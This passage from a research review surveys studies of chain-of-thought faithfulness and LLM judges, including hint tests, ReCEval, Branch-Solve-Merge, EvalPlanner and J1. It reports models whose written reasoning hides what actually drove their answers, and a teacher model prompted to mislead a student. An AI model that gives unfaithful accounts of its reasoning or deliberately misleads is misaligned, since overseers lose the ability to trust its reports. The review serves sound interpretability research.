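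Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, draw on results like these to argue that a chain of thought is not a sufficient explanation without further checks. They require that a faithful chain's steps matter to the conclusion, that the conclusion depend on the steps, that the chain include every important cause, and that the reasoning be sound. The second requirement is close to MURMUR's definition. One failure they describe is silent correction, in which a model writes that the long side of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct value, 13, without noting the change. A program can't do this, because if one module returns 16, the next receives 16.

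Executed programs do less well on the requirement to include every important cause. MURMUR's path shows which column the search picked but not why the value function scored it above the alternatives. Executed programs also cover fewer tasks, a point Young makes about Faithful CoT, a method by Lyu and colleagues that translates a question into code and runs the code. The result is faithful by construction, but many open-ended questions can't be translated into code.

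Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, defend free text against the hint test. A chain that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being false. To see whether such chains still affect the answer, they gave a model the original question without the hint, along with the chain it had written when the hint was present. In all three small models they tested this way, a chain written after a hint attributed to a professor made the hinted answer more likely, even though the chain never mentioned the professor. This means that part of the hint's influence passed through the written reasoning.

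These chains partly meet MURMUR's definition because the text helped cause the answer. They would still mislead a reader about where the answer came from, so a causal link between steps and answer is not enough for an honest account. One weakness of the experiment is that the model judging whether a chain mentioned the hint was right in only 36% of the cases where it reported a mention, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. But Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on chains that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions.

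Barez and colleagues discuss another argument for free text among the objections to their view. On hard problems, a model may be unable to reach the answer without writing out the intermediate steps. The chain is then part of the computation, much as MURMUR's path is. They accept that this can happen but warn that a model may reason in its chain on one question and, on the next, write a chain that plays no part in producing its answer.

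The most direct parallel to Saha's simulation study is more encouraging for prose than any of the hint tests. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers in ordinary sentences. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer to a slightly different case, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

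gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6/20, or 30%. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models, and the researchers drew the same conclusions when they replaced the explanations with chains of thought. Unlike the summarization study, this one had thousands of cases and predictors with no stake in the result, although the predictors were models, not people. Hong and Roth (2026) also ran a before-and-after test with human users in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

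Most of this gain remained when Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. The models' own explanations gave a larger gain in every family, so they do seem to convey something about the particular model, but most of the gain does not depend on it.

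Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were also worse than none, because they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to drive straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

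## The move to teaching and judging language models

In 2022, Saha also began to study free-text explanations from language models. In *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?* (2022), Saha, Hase and colleagues compared explanations by people with those by GPT-3, a large model from OpenAI.

The questions came from Winogrande, a dataset of sentences with a blank and two options to fill it. In one, people can't get a bookcase through a door because the blank "was not narrow enough", and the answer is the bookcase. To rank the questions by difficulty, the researchers trained a smaller model on them and averaged the probability it gave to the correct option over the course of training. They then gave crowdworkers and GPT-3 the correct answers and had them explain each one with an if-then rule, using X and Y in place of the options. For the bookcase, GPT-3 wrote "If X is not narrow enough, then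 Y can't get through." The rule reads well but is wrong, because Y stands for the door and it was the bookcase that couldn't get through.

Other people compared the two sets of rules. GPT-3's rules were as grammatical as the human ones at every level of difficulty. On easy questions they also supported the answer about as well, though the human rules applied to more situations. On hard questions the human rules were clearly better, and the share of comparisons they won was 40 percentage points higher than GPT-3's for supporting the answer and 38 points higher for applying broadly. People also struggled with the hard questions, and only about two thirds of their rules for them were general enough to be acceptable.

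Fluency was a poor guide to quality on the questions where a reader most needs an explanation. The study did not concern faithfulness, because GPT-3 and the crowdworkers were both explaining the dataset's answer rather than their own. The only required structure was the if-then template, which was used partly to make the judging less subjective.

### A teacher with a budget

An explanation can also be useful by helping someone else get the answer right. Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, tested this with two language models, a student and a teacher. The student normally writes its own chain of thought and then answers. The teacher can replace that chain with its own explanation, which leaves out the answer. Explaining uses resources, so a budget limits the share of questions on which the teacher may step in.

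To choose the questions, the teacher estimates how much its explanation would raise the student's confidence, meaning the probability the student gives to the correct answer:

expected utility = confidence with the teacher's explanation − confidence with the student's own

The teacher makes both estimates by imitating the student. Its prompt contains a few of the student's past answers, with and without help, and the teacher answers the new question as the student would. It then explains the questions with the highest expected utility.

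Suppose the budget allows one explanation for three questions. The teacher predicts that its help would raise the student's confidence from 0.30 to 0.80 on a history question and from 0.20 to 0.25 on a physics question, but lower it from 0.70 to 0.40 on a geography question. The utilities are 0.50, 0.05 and −0.30, so the teacher explains the history question. A teacher that helped where the student was least confident would choose the physics question, with an expected gain of only 0.05.

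The main tests used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. The table gives the accuracy of a small student model, Flan-T5-Large, when a larger model from the same family acts as its teacher.

| How the teacher chooses questions | No help | 20% budget | 40% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.5% | 60.4% | 61.1% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
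| Highest expected utility | 58.5% | 67.8% | 71.3% | 71.2% | 63.0% |
| Highest true utility, from the student's actual confidence | 58.5% | 76.6% | 80.8% | 81.5% | 63.0% |
| Lowest expected utility | 58.5% | 53.0% | 51.1% | 50.8% | 62.5% |

The student did better with help on 40% of the questions than with help on all of them, because some of the teacher's explanations were bad and the ranking put those last. But the teacher had the correct answers when it made the ranking. Without them, the student scored only 62.3% with help on 20% of the questions, barely better than with help on randomly chosen ones. A stronger teacher depended less on having the answers. When LLaMA-65B taught LLaMA-7B, also helping on 20% of the questions, the student scored 66.2% without the answers and 66.5% with them, against 62.3% when the questions were chosen at random.

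Saha and colleagues also had the teacher tailor its explanations to the student. They put human explanations in its prompt that had turned the student's wrong answers into right ones. One question was whether Brooke Shields could succeed at the University of Pennsylvania. The ordinary teacher wrote that Shields is an American actress and that Penn is a private Ivy League university, and the student answered no. The personalized explanation was that Shields attended Princeton, and the student answered yes. Across the dataset, LLaMA-7B's accuracy at a 20% budget was 69.0% with personalization and 66.5% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

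Some of the teaching carried over to questions the teacher had not explained. After seeing ten examples with the teacher's explanations, LLaMA-7B got 61.6% of new questions right. It got 57.9% when the examples had no explanations and 53.9% when it had written the explanations itself.

The last row of the table comes from a test of misleading teachers. The teacher brought the student down to about the level of guessing by giving its ordinary explanations where they would do the most harm. Prompting the teacher with deliberate falsehoods, such as that strawberries grow high up on a tree, did less damage. The student scored at most about three points lower than with honest teaching, and still did better than it did alone.

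None of these tests measures faithfulness. The paper leaves that to tests of simulatability, in which the student has to predict the teacher's answers, right or wrong. An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Flan-T5-Large scored 82.0% when it had the dataset's human explanations for every question, compared with 63.0% when it had the model teacher's. But the human explanations could not be faithful to any model's reasoning, because people had written them about the questions. Personalization further separates usefulness from faithfulness, because the teacher changes its explanation to suit the student while its own route to the answer stays the same.

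The experiment shows that explanations affect the student's answers, while it was never clear that PRover's proofs had such an effect. Still, Saha and colleagues warn that a model's prediction may not be faithful to the reasoning steps that precede it.

### Scoring a chain of thought as an informal proof

A chain of thought can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) quotes one that correctly identifies Earth's gravity as what keeps the Moon in orbit. Its first conclusion, that the Moon and the Earth are both planets, is false and doesn't help reach the answer. It then moves from "gravity causes orbits" to the claim that gravity makes the Moon orbit the Earth, without establishing that the Moon orbits the Earth.

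ReCEval is a method for finding such faults without a gold proof. It treats the chain as an informal proof and adds structure after the model has written it. A language tool splits each sentence into small claims, usually a conclusion and the premises offered for it. ReCEval then scores each step in three ways:

- A model trained to recognise whether one sentence follows from another estimates whether the premises support the conclusion. A looser version measures how easily another model can generate the conclusion from the premises.
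- The same kind of model looks for contradictions between the conclusion and the input or any earlier conclusion.
- A further model measures informativeness, or how much the step helps in predicting the answer.

The informativeness score is a difference between two log probabilities:

gain = log p(answer given the steps so far and this one) − log p(answer given the steps so far)

If a step raises the probability of the answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4. If the next step only rephrases it, the probability stays at 0.8 and the gain is zero. For each kind of score, the whole chain gets the score of its worst step.

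Prasad and colleagues tested ReCEval on chains with known errors, using a correlation that is 0 when the scores are unrelated to the errors and 1 when they separate good chains from bad ones perfectly. For invented facts planted in science explanations, ReCEval reached 0.89 and the best earlier method 0.62. For human ratings of the overall quality of chains that models had written for school maths problems, it reached 0.36 and the best earlier method 0.28. It was still far from reliable, and real mistakes were evidently much harder to find than planted ones. Choosing the highest-scoring of 20 chains raised one model's accuracy on the maths problems from 17.3% to 20.5%.

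Unlike the program that compared PRover's proofs with gold proofs, ReCEval has to split free text into claims and rely on other models to judge each step, so its own checks can be wrong. When the researchers supplied the correct division into claims, the correlation for the premise test on invented facts rose from 0.71 to 0.89, which means that errors in splitting the text had considerably reduced the test's accuracy.

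The scores don't establish faithfulness either, as acknowledged in the paper's limitations section. Informativeness depends on how well a separate model can predict the chain's answer from the text, even if that answer is wrong.

### One evaluation in three stages

*Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (Saha, Levy and colleagues, 2023) structures the judging of a model's output into three stages. The work is done by an LLM judge, a language model that compares the outputs of other models. In the paper's main example, two chatbots have answered a writing question about a trip to Hawaii.

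The branch stage uses only the question to list criteria for a good answer, such as relevance and clarity. The solve stage scores each answer on one criterion at a time, for example from 1 to 5, and writes a short explanation. The merge stage combines the scores, either by adding them up or by giving them to the language model for a verdict. For example, if answers A and B scored 4 and 5 for relevance, 4 and 4 for clarity, and 3 and 4 for engagement, adding the scores would give B the win by 13 to 11. The whole procedure then runs again with the answers in the opposite order. If the two runs produce different verdicts, the result is a tie.

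The table shows results on writing questions. Agreement is the proportion of verdicts that match human preferences.

| Judge and method | Agreement | Verdict changes with the order | Misses a shorter answer that people prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B, single prompt | 0.43 | 51.7% | 54.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B, criteria applied together | 0.43 | 43.0% | 54.1% |
| LLaMA-2-70B, vote over repeated judgements | 0.52 | 35.7% | 48.1% |
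| LLaMA-2-70B, Branch-Solve-Merge | 0.55 | 17.3% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4, single prompt | 0.59 | 17.3% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4, Branch-Solve-Merge | 0.62 | 17.0% | 36.8% |

Listing criteria improved agreement only when the model applied them separately, and a simple vote using a similar amount of computation achieved most of that gain. The clearest benefit was that LLaMA-2's verdicts depended much less on the order of the answers. GPT-4 was already more consistent and gained little. The last column is a weaker measure of bias because a judge can miss a good short answer for reasons other than its length, as Saha and colleagues acknowledge.

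If the merge stage only adds the scores, the scores determine the verdict, much as MURMUR's table operations determined whether a path was true. The short written explanations are not guaranteed to affect the verdict. The experiments compared the verdicts with human preferences and did not test whether the explanations gave the real reasons for the scores.

Chen, Saha and colleagues (2024) also used structure in training data. In *MAGDi*, they represented discussions among several models as graphs, with a chain of thought at each node, and trained a smaller model on the graphs.

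### Judges that write their own plans

At Meta, Saha continued to work on LLM judges, which also supply the reward signal for training other models. In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced EvalPlanner, a judge that writes an evaluation plan from the user's instruction alone, then applies the plan to two answers and gives a verdict. EvalPlanner always follows these steps in the same order, but the plan can take any form.

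In one example, the user asks for only the name and type of a restaurant from a short description. Answer A adds the location and price, while answer B gives just the two items. EvalPlanner writes a plan to check that each answer includes the right items, gives accurate values and adds nothing else. It correctly chooses B, though it also faults both answers for writing "pub" instead of "French pub", a debatable complaint that doesn't affect the result.

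Training does not penalize the judge model for flawed reasoning if its verdict is correct. For each instruction, the model writes five plans and carries out each one eight times. The researchers already know which answer should win because they produced the worse one on purpose, for example by having a model respond to an altered instruction. They train the judge to prefer chains that reach the correct verdict to chains that don't, without checking the plan or the steps. The paper describes the training as improving both plans and their execution, but in its formula the two chains in each pair share the same plan, so they differ only in how the judge carried it out.

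EvalPlanner scored 93.9% on RewardBench, a standard test for judges, up from 84.0% for the model it started from. In a smaller comparison before the preference training, free-form plans scored 86.8%, plans restricted to lists of verification questions scored 84.8%, and plans restricted to lists of criteria, the form Branch-Solve-Merge had used, scored 83.9%. A model trained to give verdicts with no written reasoning scored 86.2%, so writing it out added little until the model also learned from its correct and incorrect chains of reasoning.

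Saha and colleagues say they leave the plan open because an essay and a maths solution need different kinds of evaluation, and because designing a procedure by hand for every task is slow, hard to generalize and vulnerable to the designer's biases. The earlier papers also give reasons for their choices. The 2022 study attributes the popularity of free text to its flexibility, and the teaching study cites the benefits of free text for many reasoning tasks.

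These reasons explain particular designs, but none explains why Saha moved away from proofs and graphs. The sequence of papers suggests, but doesn't establish, that free text became more attractive as models got better at writing it, and that structure was then more useful for controlling and checking the process. The change also coincided with Saha's internships and later job at Meta. It wasn't abrupt, since MURMUR and the study of hard examples date from the same year. The direction has continued in 2026. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists Saha as a co-author of *OptimalThinkingBench*, which evaluates whether models think too much or too little.

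In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), with Saha as last author, left even more of the reasoning to the model. They trained judges by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and learns from a reward. The main reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. A variant gave the reward only if the verdict was correct with the answers in both orders. Neither an extra reward for putting the reasoning between the required markers nor a prompt telling the model to plan first, as EvalPlanner does, brought a clear gain.

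The larger J1 model scored 93.3% on RewardBench, about the same as EvalPlanner. On JudgeBench, a harder test that requires the right verdict with the responses in both orders, it scored 60.0% and EvalPlanner scored 56.6%. Whitehouse and colleagues observed that J1 learned to list criteria, write its own reference answers and recheck its work, although it was not rewarded for doing so. They believe these habits improve its judgements, but the reward does not ensure this, because reasoning with a false step receives the same reward as sound reasoning if the verdict is right.

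The verdicts offer a limited check on the reasoning. On JudgeBench, the larger J1 model changed its verdict in 20.6% of cases when the two answers swapped places. In each of these cases, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, even though J1 wrote out reasoning before both. A version of J1 that scores each answer separately avoids this problem but sometimes gives both answers the same score.

A panel of judges also can't easily make up for unchecked reasoning. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, LLM judges make such similar mistakes that adding more of them does not close the gap with a panel whose judges err independently. The same was true when the judges wrote out a chain of thought.
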